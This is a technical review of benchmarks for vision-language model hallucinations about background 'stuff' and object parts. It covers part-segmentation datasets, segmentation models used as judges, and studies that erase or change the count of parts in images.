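Other tests only partly measure invented parts. *Ground-V* (2025) puts hallucinated references and references to parts in separate subsets. After extra training on the project's data, a model called GSVA correctly returned no mask for 37.5% of absent targets, up from 9.3%, but its average overlap score on parts rose only from 21.9 to 24.1. Learning to reject absent targets evidently helped much less with finding parts. *GroundingME* (2025) has 201 items that a model should reject, but only about 50 concern a component. That is probably too few for precise comparisons, since a measured error rate of 20% on 50 items would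 have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

### Captions linked to masks

Some datasets link phrases in an open-ended caption to masks. The masks provide evidence for the caption's wording, which isn't limited to each mask's one fixed name. *Panoptic Narrative Grounding* (2021) did this for COCO images, with masks for both things and stuff. Earlier work had mostly linked phrases to boxes around things.

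*COCONut-PanCap* (2025) builds longer captions on COCONut's corrected masks. A VLM drafts a description of the marked regions from the image with the masks drawn over it, and people edit and verify the draft. The captions average 203 words in 11 sentences, so they should mention far more stuff than COCO's short captions.

Such captions would make better references for a scorer like ALOHa. If the reference links "pale, cloudy sky" to a region, the scorer is much less likely to mark a correct mention of a cloudy sky as a hallucination, and anyone who doubts the label can inspect the region. The links also connect different names for the same region, so if a caption says "the shore" and the mask is labelled "grass", a scorer could accept both.

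The links are much weaker evidence of absence. A caption might mention smoke from a tractor when nobody drew a mask for the smoke, so an unlinked phrase isn't necessarily false. A region without a phrase may have seemed unimportant to the people who edited the caption. Since panoptic masks don't separate parts, a phrase such as "the tractor's rear wheel" could link only to the whole tractor, which would still have a mask if the wheel were missing.

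Using a VLM for the first draft carries another risk. Editors can easily correct an invented dog, but they may miss an invented "wall in the background" when checking hundreds of captions. If the model under test tends to invent the same wall, its hallucination will match the reference.

### SAM 3 as an automatic judge

Because SAM 3 isn't restricted to a fixed list of objects, it could in principle check every claim in a caption. A program would extract phrases such as "wet sand" and "bicycle basket", run SAM 3 on each, and count a phrase as hallucinated if SAM 3 returned no mask. This would need no reference captions and could cover stuff and parts as well as things.

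No published study appears to have tested SAM 3 as a judge of hallucinations about stuff or parts. Carion and colleagues designed it to determine whether something is present separately from locating it, which makes it better suited to the task than a tool that always returns a region. But they report that it has trouble with terms outside its training domains, which could include rare materials or small components.

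A mask alone is weak evidence that a claim is true. *Dense360* (2025) describes a pipeline in which one model turns a caption into a box and an earlier version of SAM fills in the mask. Because the caption determines where SAM draws the mask, the mask will match the caption even if the caption is wrong about the image. SAM 3 doesn't need the box. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains that it searches the image for features that match the text. Its results therefore depend on the associations it has learned between words and images.

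The VLM under test has learned associations similar to the judge's, possibly from similar data. If snowboards nearly always appear on snow in the training images, both models may report snow in a picture of a snowboard on a sand dune, and the judge would then confirm the hallucination. A detector can make the same kind of mistake with parts. Researchers can test for this by editing a wheel out of a picture and running the detector again.

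Let $H$ be the share of a model's claims that are false, $a$ the share of these false claims that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of true claims that it rejects. Then

$$\text{observed hallucination rate} = H(1-a) + (1-H)b.$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about stuff and 100 are false, so $H = 0.10$. In earlier tests, the judge wrongly accepted 10% of random absent phrases and rejected 2% of true claims. If it performed equally well on this model's claims, the observed rate would be $0.090 + 0.018 = 10.8\%$. But the model's false claims concentrate where the scene suggests something that isn't there, which is where the judge is most likely to fail. If it accepts 60% of them, the observed rate is $0.040 + 0.018 = 5.8\%$.

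Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. A second model with different training might hallucinate less ($H = 0.08$) but make mistakes that the judge usually catches ($a = 0.10$). Its observed rate would be $0.072 + 0.018 = 9.0\%$, so it would look worse than the first model.

Testing the judge on a general set such as SA-Co/Gold can't rule this out, even with several annotators per phrase. People need to check the judge on claims the tested model made, including those the judge accepted. In the example with shared errors, checking only the 58 rejected claims would confirm 40 hallucinations and miss the other 60. A random sample of 200 accepted claims would contain about 13 false ones, enough to reveal the problem.

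Using several judges helps only if they fail in different cases. ALOHa's language model doesn't receive the image, so it can't mistake sand for snow, but it can make other errors, such as adding a "dining table" that wasn't in the reference captions. If a text-based scorer and SAM 3 disagree about a claim, the image is a good candidate for a human check. If they agree, they can still both be wrong, but probably less often than two segmentation models that agree.

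### A missing hallucination rate for stuff

No one appears to have published a hallucination rate for stuff alone. The closest tests combine stuff with things, leave stuff out, or measure something else.

| Scorer | Source of labels | Stuff | Parts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE with SEEM | Segmentation program | Not stated | Not stated | False "yes" answers |
| ALOHa | Human captions and a COCO detector | If a reference mentions it | If a reference mentions them | Support for each phrase in a caption |
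| OpenCHAIR | Reference captions | No separate rule | No separate rule | Share of objects judged hallucinated |
| AMBER | Human lists of visible objects | Included, but not scored separately | No stated rule | Share of listed nouns that are wrong |
| HalluSegBench | Masks for original and edited images | No separate score | No separate score | False masks |
| GroundingSuite | Filtered VLM descriptions with masks | Separate category | Separate category | Ability to find what is present |

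Even detailed classifications of hallucinations tend to leave out stuff and parts. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ten types, including invented objects, wrong counts, wrong colours and misread text, but none specific to stuff or parts. Its example of a wrong count involves whole objects, with two cats where there are three.

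Their method could still fill the gap. They had a language model rewrite accurate captions so that each contained one false detail, then checked which version the VLM under test assigned a higher probability. With a standard visual encoder, the false version received the higher probability 2.0% of the time for invented objects and 7.3% for wrong counts. The same test could change "a gravel path" to "a grassy path" or say that a three-legged stool has four legs. It would show which of two descriptions a model assigns a higher probability, but not how often the model makes such false claims unprompted.

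Adapting AMBER is the quickest way to get a rate based on a model's own descriptions. Its annotators have already listed background in every image, so the remaining work is to divide the vocabulary into stuff and things and score the two groups separately. The division would be better done by hand. When *Diffusion Models for Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2023) used ChatGPT to sort COCO-Stuff's 171 classes, the result matched the official division 88.9% of the time, so about 19 classes were misclassified. In another list, ChatGPT put "blanket" under stuff and "towel" under things. Sorting by hand is manageable, since Caesar and colleagues did it for 600 nouns in their study of captions.

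AMBER's sample would probably be large enough. If a model mentioned three kinds of stuff per image, AMBER would yield about 3,000 claims, and a measured rate of 5% would have a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, or somewhat more because errors in the same image aren't independent. The labels would be a larger source of uncertainty. Annotators who list "all visible objects" may still forget the ceiling, but at a 5% rate people would need to recheck only about 150 apparent hallucinations.

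## Part-segmentation datasets as a record of which parts are visible

COCO-Stuff has no masks for parts, and AMBER has no stated rule about them. Part-segmentation datasets look more promising because they contain separate masks for wheels, legs and handles. But researchers built them to train and test programs that outline parts, so a missing mask can mean several things.

### What the main datasets record

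PASCAL-Part adds part masks to the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2010. Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), who introduced it in *Detect What You Can*, wanted to detect animals even when they were bent into odd shapes or partly hidden. They describe the object parts as "fully annotated" but also point out that the parts of a small animal are hard to make out. A distant sheep without an ear mask may therefore still have its ears in view. The dataset's home page, *pascal parts*, lists the parts each class can have. A bicycle can have a front wheel, back wheel, chain wheel, handlebar, saddle and headlights. Boats, chairs, dining tables and sofas have no part masks.

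PASCAL Panoptic Parts combines these masks with labels for 80 stuff classes, so the same photograph could supply questions about both grass and wheels. Meletis, Wen and colleagues explain how they merged the two sources in *Cityscapes-Panoptic-Parts and PASCAL-Panoptic-Parts datasets for Scene Understanding* (2020). Their format allows one part label per pixel, but the original masks overlap because a nose is part of a head. They gave the nose priority, so a program should count a head as visible if it finds a nose, even if no pixel has the label "head". They also note that it is hard to assess how complete the original annotations are.

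*PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023) covers 75 classes of everyday object. Its images come from first-person videos and from LVIS, which relabels COCO's images with a longer list of objects. Annotators saw a list of all the parts that an object's class can have and outlined the visible ones. This suits presence labels well because it makes annotators consider each part. They could reject an object that was too small, blurred or hidden. About 209,000 of the 274,000 outlined objects from LVIS have part masks. An object without part masks was most likely rejected, so it should not count as an object without visible parts. PACO also flags the images in which the masks for a particular part may be incomplete.

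For many objects and parts, PACO's annotators also recorded colour, pattern, reflectance and 13 possible materials, including which ones do not apply. A benchmark could use these labels to catch a caption that calls a metal table wooden. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) uses PACO's labels largely because they include attributes.

*PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) has larger, clearer objects but shorter lists of parts. The team selected 158 classes from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs sorted by their main object, and asked annotators to outline every visible, distinguishable part, however small. The only part labels for a four-legged animal are head, body, foot and tail, and horns count as part of the head. The team dropped images with several suitable objects, and images where obstructions or the viewpoint left no proper parts to outline. These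 exclusions make the labels cleaner but remove many of the difficult cases that a hallucination test should include.

Zhou and colleagues report that parts are labeled exhaustively in ADE20K's 2,000 validation images but not in its 20,210 training images. The share of objects with any part labels is unclear. Zhou and colleagues report 76% of object instances, while Ramanathan and colleagues count about 59,000 of 435,000 objects with part masks, or 14%. The two teams may have counted different things. *Visual Recognition by Request* (2022) calls the part labels sparse and suggests that this is why earlier work had not reported part-level results on ADE20K.

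ADE20K's open list of names makes it hard to infer that a part is absent, too. The street-scene parts listed in *Self-Supervised Learning of Object Parts for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) include both "drain pipe" and "pipe drain", so a part that isn't labeled under one name may be labeled under the other.

| Dataset | Images | Object classes | Part classes | Exhaustive part labels? | Hidden or cut-off parts |
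|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 10,103 | 20 (16 with parts) | 194 | Described as full | No stated rule, but VOC flags occluded and truncated objects |
| PASCAL Panoptic Parts | 10,103 | 20 (16 with parts), plus stuff | 194 | Hard to verify | Same as PASCAL-Part, with a "void" label for ambiguous pixels |
| PACO | 76,700 | 75 | 456 | Flags mark the exceptions | Masks for visible parts only; annotators could reject heavily hidden objects |
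| PartImageNet | 24,095 | 158 | 13 | Yes, for visible and distinguishable parts | Masks exclude whatever blocks the view |
| ADE20K | 22,210 | 2,693, including stuff | 476 | Only in the validation images | Marks for occluded and cropped objects |

The part classes in PACO and PartImageNet are not directly comparable, because a chair's leg and a dog's leg are separate classes in PACO, while PartImageNet uses the same 13 part names across all its categories.

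### From part masks to questions

A program can turn these masks into yes-or-no questions in four steps.

1. Pick an object that has at least one part mask, which shows that an annotator looked for its parts.
2. List the parts that its class can have in that dataset.
3. Label each part that has a mask "visible".
4. Label a part without a mask "not visible" if it was on the annotator's list and the annotation is exhaustive for it. Otherwise, label it "unclear".

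A missing mask shows at most that a part is not visible. The part may be hidden, outside the frame or missing from the object. The question should therefore be "Is a bell visible on the bicycle?" rather than "Does the bicycle have a bell?"

Suppose a bicycle has a mask for each of its two wheels and one for its saddle, but none for a bell. The table shows the correct answers, assuming the annotators would have labelled a bell if they had noticed one.

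| Question | Exhaustive dataset | Non-exhaustive dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Is a wheel visible? | Yes | Yes |
| Is a saddle visible? | Yes | Yes |
| Is a bell visible? | No | Unclear |
| How many wheels are visible? | Two | At least two |
| Does the bicycle have a bell? | Unclear | Unclear |

If a caption mentions the wheels, the saddle and a bell, one of the three parts, the bell, counts as hallucinated when the caption is scored against the exhaustive dataset. With the non-exhaustive dataset, only the wheels and the saddle can be scored, and both are correct.

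Treating every missing mask in the second dataset as a "no" would inflate the hallucination rate, as other wrong "absent" labels do. Suppose 200 of 1,000 bicycles without a bell mask have a visible bell. If a model correctly reports 180 of these bells and falsely reports a bell on 40 of the other 800 bicycles, its hallucination rate would appear to be 22% (220/1,000) instead of 5% (40/800).

ADE20K could supply both versions of this example, one from its validation images and one from its training images. "Bell" appears among its street-scene parts, although the published list doesn't connect it with bicycles. PASCAL-Part, PACO and PartImageNet don't list a bell as a bicycle part, so even a complete set of masks from these datasets wouldn't show whether a bicycle has one.

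PACO leaves out the bell because Ramanathan and colleagues collected part names from labelled diagrams on the web and kept only parts that are visible in most examples of an object. Parts that some bicycles have and others lack are often the most useful for a hallucination test, because a model can't reliably guess the answer. PACO does list a basket, which would make a better question than the handlebar.

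PACO also treats all of an object's parts as absent from images that don't contain the object. That works for scoring predicted masks of bicycle wheels, but it produces poor hallucination questions. A model that recognises that there is no bicycle is unlikely to report a bicycle's saddle. If a loose wheel is leaning against a wall, the right answer to "Is there a wheel?" is yes, even without a bicycle. Questions about a missing part of an object that is present are harder and less ambiguous.

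### Why masks can give the wrong count

Counting masks gives the number of parts only if each part has its own mask. PACO uses one mask for all of a car's wheels and one for all of a dog's legs, so a three-legged dog and a four-legged dog each have one leg mask.

A program could instead count the connected regions in the mask, but an object in front of a part can split that part into two regions, and two parts that touch can merge into one. Suppose a dog's four legs are all visible, but its hind legs cross and form one region, while each front leg forms its own. The program would count three legs and mark a model's correct answer of four as a hallucination. If a thin post also split one front leg into two regions, the program would count four, but only because the two errors cancel out.

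Splitting can affect training data too. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to locate parts. They needed boxes for a dataset that had only masks, so they drew one around each connected region. If a hand covers the middle of a mug's handle, the handle would get two boxes, and the model would learn that there are two handles.

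PartImageNet probably has separate masks for repeated parts. None of its categories has more than five part names, yet about 20% of its images have seven or more part annotations. For example, four feet, a head, a body and a tail would make seven. But the masks exclude anything that blocks the view, so an object in front of a foot can split the foot's mask in two, and He and colleagues don't say whether the two pieces count as one annotation or two.

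PASCAL-Part avoids the problem for some animals by naming each leg. A dog's legs can be labelled left front, right front, left back and right back, so a program can count how many of these labels have a mask. Each horse leg has separate upper and lower masks, so a program should count a leg once if either half or both are visible.

These names also limit what the dataset can record. It has no name for a dog's fifth leg, so its labels cannot represent an edited image that shows one. But PASCAL-Part does let some parts, such as a car's wheels, occur several times in one object. PASCAL Panoptic Parts doesn't distinguish one wheel from another on the same car, because its format numbers the cars but not their wheels. For a test of counting, the original masks for cats and dogs are probably the safest choice, though a person should still check images where something crosses a leg.

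### Outlining a part and believing that it is there

Most part benchmarks measure how accurately a VLM outlines parts, rather than whether it hallucinates them. If a VLM correctly reports that a bicycle has a visible wheel but outlines the wheel poorly, that error isn't a hallucination. Reporting a bell that isn't there is.

Blume, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities to some extent in *PARTONOMY*. The core of their benchmark has 862 part labels for 534 kinds of object, in 1,068 images. For comparison, PartImageNet++, a successor to PartImageNet, has 818 part labels for 1,000 kinds of object. A typical question asks which visible parts an agricultural plane has. The model chooses one of five answers and outlines the parts.

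The score for the outlines is gIoU, the average overlap between predicted and correct masks. For part $i$, let $O_i$ be the area that the two masks share and $U_i$ the area that at least one of them covers. Then for $N$ parts

$$\text{gIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{O_1}{U_1} + \frac{O_2}{U_2} + \dots + \frac{O_N}{U_N}\right).$$

A perfect mask scores 100%, and a missing mask scores 0%. LISA-13B, an early VLM that can produce masks, scored 5.9%. It could have got this score by outlining every part badly, or by outlining one part in ten fairly well and missing the rest.

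For the 5.9% measurement, Blume and colleagues gave each model the correct answer and asked only for the masks. Every part the model had to outline was in the picture, so the figure is not evidence of hallucination. SEEM, the program that supplied labels for one version of POPE, scored only 13.5% when given the correct part names, so it would be a risky source of labels for parts.

The multiple-choice answers are more relevant. Blume and colleagues made the wrong answers by adding, removing or replacing parts. They favoured parts that tend to occur with those in the picture, as in POPE's adversarial questions. A model's precision is the share of the parts in its chosen answers that are correct. The rest are parts that the annotators did not mark as visible, so their share is close to a measure of hallucination.

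Blume and colleagues tested four models before and after extra training on part data. PLUM is their own model.

| Model | gIoU before | gIoU after | Wrong parts before | Wrong parts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-13B | 5.9% | 33.6% | 11.6% | 24.5% |
| PixelLM-13B | 6.8% | 36.8% | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| GLaMM | 5.3% | 36.6% | 16.2% | 24.1% |
| PLUM | 14.5% | 36.2% | 13.4% | 17.1% |

After training, all four models outlined parts much better but chose answers with a larger share of wrong parts. LISA's share of wrong parts more than doubled, to slightly above the 23.8% that random choices would produce. The share of visible parts missing from its answers fell from 32.7% to 2.0%, so its errors shifted from omitting parts to inventing them. The other three models also omitted more parts after training.

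This is good evidence that gIoU can't replace a hallucination rate, but weaker evidence about how often models invent parts in ordinary use, because a model had to choose one of five lists even if it would never have written any of them. Blume and colleagues also note that the models gave the lists nearly equal probabilities because the lists share many words, so small differences in phrasing could have changed the choice.

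Blume and colleagues used multiple choice because, in a free description, a model might say "clip" where the label is "clamp", or name a visible part that nobody had annotated. Anyone who scores captions against part masks will face both problems. They also observed models listing parts that seemed to come from knowledge learned from text, such as "a fish must have a fin". A model that does this will usually be right about ordinary fish, so the behavior is hard to detect in ordinary photographs.

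### Parts and whole objects in the same benchmark

Mehrab and colleagues reported more recent results in July 2026. Their model, built on Qwen3-VL-4B, first locates the whole object, then looks for the part inside it, then checks its answer. They rewarded it for each step during training. The table compares its gIoU with some other models' scores. The first two columns of scores use about 1,000 object queries and 10,000 part queries on 851 images from PASCAL-Part.

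| Model | Whole objects, PASCAL-Part | Parts, PASCAL-Part | Parts, PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 83.5% | 13.8% | 29.9% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 86.7% | 27.4% | 45.6% |
| SAM 3 | 85.3% | 33.1% | 53.9% |
| Mehrab and colleagues' model | 87.5% | 38.6% | 56.9% |

All four models did far worse on parts than on whole objects. One reason is that they sometimes outline the whole object, such as a mug when the query was for its handle. Another is that the same pixel error lowers gIoU more on small regions. If a predicted mask has the right size and shape but is five pixels too far left, it scores about 90% on a square object 100 pixels wide and 33% on a square part 10 pixels wide.

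Prompt wording also has a large effect on scores. With Mehrab and colleagues' detailed instructions, the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B scored 22.0% on PartImageNet. Only 56.6% of its answers followed the required format, and the rest scored zero. With a plain request for boxes and points, the same model scored 50.2%. The lower score therefore mainly reflects the model's difficulty with the instructions and is weak evidence of whether it could see the parts.

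None of these scores directly measures hallucination, because Mehrab and colleagues asked only about parts known to be in the image. A model that marked some region for every query would lose no points for it. The results still matter to anyone who wants to use SAM 3 to check captions. If it often fails to find real parts, it will reject true claims about them, although a low gIoU can also come from masks in the right place with poor outlines.

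With a small change, this benchmark could test whether models hallucinate parts. The prompt already includes an instruction to return an empty list if nothing matches the query. Researchers could add queries for parts that exhaustive labels mark as not visible and count how often the model returns a region anyway. They should also ask the same model a yes-or-no question about whether each part is visible. If it answers "no" but still marks a region when asked to locate the part, the mask may come from a tendency to always return something. If it answers "yes" for a bell that isn't visible and then marks the handlebar, it has hallucinated the bell, and the mask shows what it mistook for one.

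## What models say when parts are removed or their number is changed

Part masks rarely prove that a part is missing, but editing the picture removes most of the doubt. Someone who erases the engines from a photograph of an aeroplane knows where they were visible and can check that nothing now covers that spot. If a person verifies each edit, almost no "absent" labels should be wrong. HalluSegBench uses the same idea to swap whole objects.

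The original picture also serves as a control. If a model finds the engines in the original and still reports them in the edited one, the mistake can't come from an inability to recognize engines. Researchers call the edited picture a counterfactual image, meaning one that departs from what is normal.

An edit can remove or add parts, so the same wrong answer can invent parts in one picture and omit them in another. A model that always answers "four" when asked how many legs a dog has invents a leg if the dog in the picture has three and omits one if it has five. In general, when the picture shows $t$ parts and the model answers $a$, it invents $a - t$ parts if $a > t$ and omits $t - a$ if $a < t$. Only the invented parts are hallucinations, but several studies use a single term, either "bias" or "hallucination", for both errors.

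### Parts erased from photographs

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, erased a part, such as an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser or a drain hole, from each of 118 pictures. They made most of the edits with Nano Banana 2, an image-editing model, and the rest with an eraser tool, and discarded any that failed or looked unnatural. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Asking about visibility avoids the ambiguity of POPE's phrase "in the image". A wrong answer about an edited picture means the model has hallucinated the missing part.

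The table shows how often each model found the part in the original picture and how often it correctly answered "not visible" for the edited one. In the last two columns, the model also received, before or after its first answer, a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part. The brackets give the change in percentage points, recalculated from the percentages because some of the printed changes are 0.9 points too low.

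| Model | Found in original | "Not visible" in edited picture | With detector report before answering | With detector report after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 75.4% | 72.0% (−3.4) | 82.2% (+6.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 70.3% | 72.9% (+2.6) | 66.9% (−3.4) |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 58.5% | 65.3% (+6.8) | 66.9% (+8.4) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 58.5% | 72.9% (+14.4) | 76.3% (+17.8) |
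| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 64.4% (+6.8) | 64.4% (+6.8) |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1% | 52.5% | 61.0% (+8.5) | 56.8% (+4.3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9% | 49.2% | 61.9% (+12.7) | 52.5% (+3.3) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 48.3% | 66.1% (+17.8) | 73.7% (+25.4) |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 47.5% | 64.4% (+16.9) | 56.8% (+9.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 57.6% (+13.5) | 48.3% (+4.2) |

The models found the part in 93.2% to 98.3% of the original pictures but reported its absence in only 44.1% to 75.4% of the edited ones, where it had been erased. The ranking of the models depends on how one scores "hard to see", which is wrong for an erased part but less likely to mislead a user than "clearly visible". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest correct answers, but it also chose "clearly visible" least often, in 16.1% of cases, and chose "hard to see" in 39.8%. Qwen 3.5 Flash chose "clearly visible"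 in 51.7% of cases and "hard to see" in 0.8%.

The detector's report raised the average share of correct answers by 9.7 points when it came first and by 8.3 points when it came afterwards. Guo and colleagues conclude that outside correction does not fix most of these hallucinations. But discounting such a report may be reasonable, because the simulated detector returned "undetected" with low confidence, which could be read as an uncertain result, and real detectors often miss parts that are in plain view. The team also supplied the report only for edited pictures. A model that deferred to the detector would have scored higher without any better reading of the picture, and it would have made new mistakes on the originals.

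Tests of two real detectors show how unreliable such reports can be. OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, scores each detection and reports those above a threshold. At the default threshold, it found the part in only 47.4% of the originals but was right on 83.8% of the edited pictures. With the threshold low enough to find the part in 80.5% of the originals, it was right on only 41.5% of the edited pictures, and in one of them it mistook a bubbler hole (a water outlet) for the erased drain hole. YOLOE, a similar program, found 8% of the parts at its default threshold and 69.5% at a much lower one, where it was right on 54.2% of the edited pictures.

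Even with the threshold that worked best on the test pictures, OWLv2 was correct on 65.7% of all the pictures and YOLOE on 61.0%. The weakest VLMs averaged about 71% across the original and edited pictures. So these detectors would be unreliable for checking whether a caption mentions a part that isn't there.

Guo and colleagues let three models crop the picture and adjust its brightness and contrast, but these tools made little difference. The share of correct answers rose by 4.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.2 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, and did not change for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In one case, a model cropped the picture so that the stabiliser was obviously missing, then said that the crop had cut it off. In terms of the four states of a part, the model treated a missing part as one outside the frame.

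More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 65.3% of the edited pictures with no reasoning, 66.1% with low effort and 57.6% with the highest effort. The decline is small enough to be chance. At the highest effort, the model chose "clearly visible" less often than with no reasoning (20.3% against 26.3%) and "hard to see" more often (22.0% against 8.5%). A model trained earlier on pictures where the missing object was easier to notice was right only about 42% of the time.

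With 118 pictures, a score near 58% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is probably real, but the order of the models in the middle means little. A bigger limitation is that people selected the pictures by hand, and Guo and colleagues describe the set as a stress test, not a representative sample. The results are good evidence that capable models often invent erased parts when asked about them, but they don't measure how often this happens with ordinary photographs, or in captions, where nobody has asked about the part.

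### An extra leg on 91 animals

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed counts instead of erasing a part entirely. Their benchmark, VLMBias, covers seven domains: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on 66 unmodified images but averaged 17.05% on the modified images. In 75.7% of cases, the models gave the answer that would be right for the familiar version, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo with four.

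The 17.05% is a plain average over the seven domains, most of which have little to do with object parts. It also includes a score of 50.87% on optical illusions, where the questions are yes-or-no and guessing would score about 50%. The average over the other six domains is 11.4%.

The models' accuracy on animal legs was 2.12%. The images show 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, and accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals. GPT-4.1 did best, at 9.52%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none right and gave the canonical count every time. Because every edit adds a leg, a canonical answer omits a leg that is in the image, so the low accuracy is not evidence that models hallucinate legs.

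People can easily see the extra legs. In a study with 78 participants, those who saw an edited animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time, while those who saw it for a fifth of a second were correct 50% of the time. The models also failed when they were shown the original and the edited animal side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. They correctly answered "no" for only 11.76% of the pairs.

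Two models released later in 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did little better on legs, scoring 4.76% and 2.56%. Much smaller models did far better if their training had included pointing at objects. Moondream-2B, which counts by producing a list of coordinates, scored 74.36%. Molmo-72B scored 48.90% overall and 90.11% when it pointed at the legs before answering. Telling the original five models to locate each leg and count them one by one raised their average to only 2.80%.

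Vo and colleagues also tested whether the visual encoder fails to capture the extra leg. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output from a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time. The full model was right only 49.71% of the time and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the encoder captures the leg and the language model overrides it. A classifier trained on thousands of such images might detect traces of the editing instead of the leg. But a second classifier, trained on simple drawings of four or five rectangles, scored 99.42%, so the encoder can at least represent a difference of one.

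### Counts changed in both directions

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested both added and removed parts. They used an image model to generate a normal picture, then to change the number of one part and leave the rest alone. Examples include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. People checked every pair and regenerated those that failed. The final set has 554 pairs in 17 categories, including mammals, vehicles, flags and logos.

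The questions take the form "How many legs does this parrot have?" In the main version, the model chooses from four options: the canonical count, the edited count and two others. Accuracy averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones across 16 models:

- **Qwen:** Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B and 32B), Qwen3.5 (4B, 9B and 27B), Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B.
- **Gemma:** Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and Gemma 4 (E2B, 12B and 31B).
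- **Closed models:** GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

These include models from mid-2026, so the problem persists in newer models than those Vo and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones. Gemma-4-31B did best on the edited pictures, with 64.6%, followed by Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, except in Gemma 3. All these scores are with reasoning switched off.

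The models gave the canonical count for 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were canonical counts. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, the figure would have been 33%. The results were similar without options, when seeing the canonical count listed could not have encouraged the models to choose it. In that test, accuracy was 46.8% and about 74% of the errors were canonical counts.

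People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. The comparison somewhat favours people, because each of their answers is the majority vote of 25 annotators who had first passed a counting test. Six of the ten pictures in that test had abnormal counts, so the annotators knew to expect them. But these advantages can't explain a gap of 48 points, especially since individuals did nearly as well in the study by Vo and colleagues.

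The models got 82% of the edited buildings right but only 20% of the insects, spiders and other crawling creatures, for which they gave the canonical count 73% of the time. Accuracy fell as the number of parts rose, from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more, so some of the errors are probably ordinary miscounting, particularly on animals with many legs. But pictures with one part or none, most of which had lost parts, were also hard, although they need almost no counting.

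### Models invent missing parts more often than they omit extra ones

The models gave the canonical count 64% to 67% of the time when an edit had removed parts, depending on how many were gone, but only 22% to 36% of the time when an edit had added parts. By this measure, they were about two to three times as likely to count a missing part as to overlook an extra one.

The overall rate of 39.1% hides this difference. That rate is much closer to the rates for additions, so most of CounterCount's edits must add parts. A different mixture of edits would change the overall rate for the same models. Suppose a model gives the canonical count for 65% of removals and 30% of additions. With 100 pictures of each kind, its overall rate is 47.5%. With 20 removals and 180 additions, it is 33.5%. The rate for removals alone, which is 65% in both cases, is the better measure of how often a model hallucinates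 parts.

Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an added one. A third tail is visible in the picture, while a missing tail leaves only background. The wording of the question may also contribute, since "How many horns does this unicorn have?" implies at least one and makes "zero" an odd answer. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the models tested on MissingBench-Verified could choose "not visible" and still hallucinated the part in 25% to 56% of the edited pictures.

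The VLMBias results on animal legs seem to contradict this pattern, since the models tested gave the usual number of legs for 94% of animals with an added leg. Those models were older, and the edits were smaller. A fifth leg is easier to miss than four extra heads on a giraffe. So the difference between removals and additions may depend on the part and the size of the change. A fair test would compare adding one leg with removing one leg on the same animals.

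### Hints, blurring and attention

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the picture, partly to find out why they fail. Replacing the animal's name in the question, so that "this parrot" became "this animal", had almost no effect. The models evidently recognise the animal from the picture and don't need its name in the question to give the canonical answer.

They then blurred everything except the parts to be counted, to make the animal or object harder to recognise. Accuracy on the edited pictures rose by 4.3 points, and the share of canonical answers fell by 4.8. They attribute the gain to weaker recognition. Another explanation is that the sharp areas show the model where to look. Blurring the picture while keeping some irrelevant area sharp would help separate the two explanations.

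Telling the models that some images were digitally altered and asking them to count only what they could see had an effect of the same size, raising average accuracy from 49.5% to 53.8%. The human annotators scored 97.5%, but they had already seen altered images in their qualifying test, so 53.8% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points in the four models the team tested with it, two sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In MissingBench-Verified, however, more reasoning brought no gain for GPT-5.2. The two studies don't clearly conflict, because both effects are small and the reasoning test used a single run with random sampling. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with longer reasoning, to about 40% on some of the questions, and then declined.

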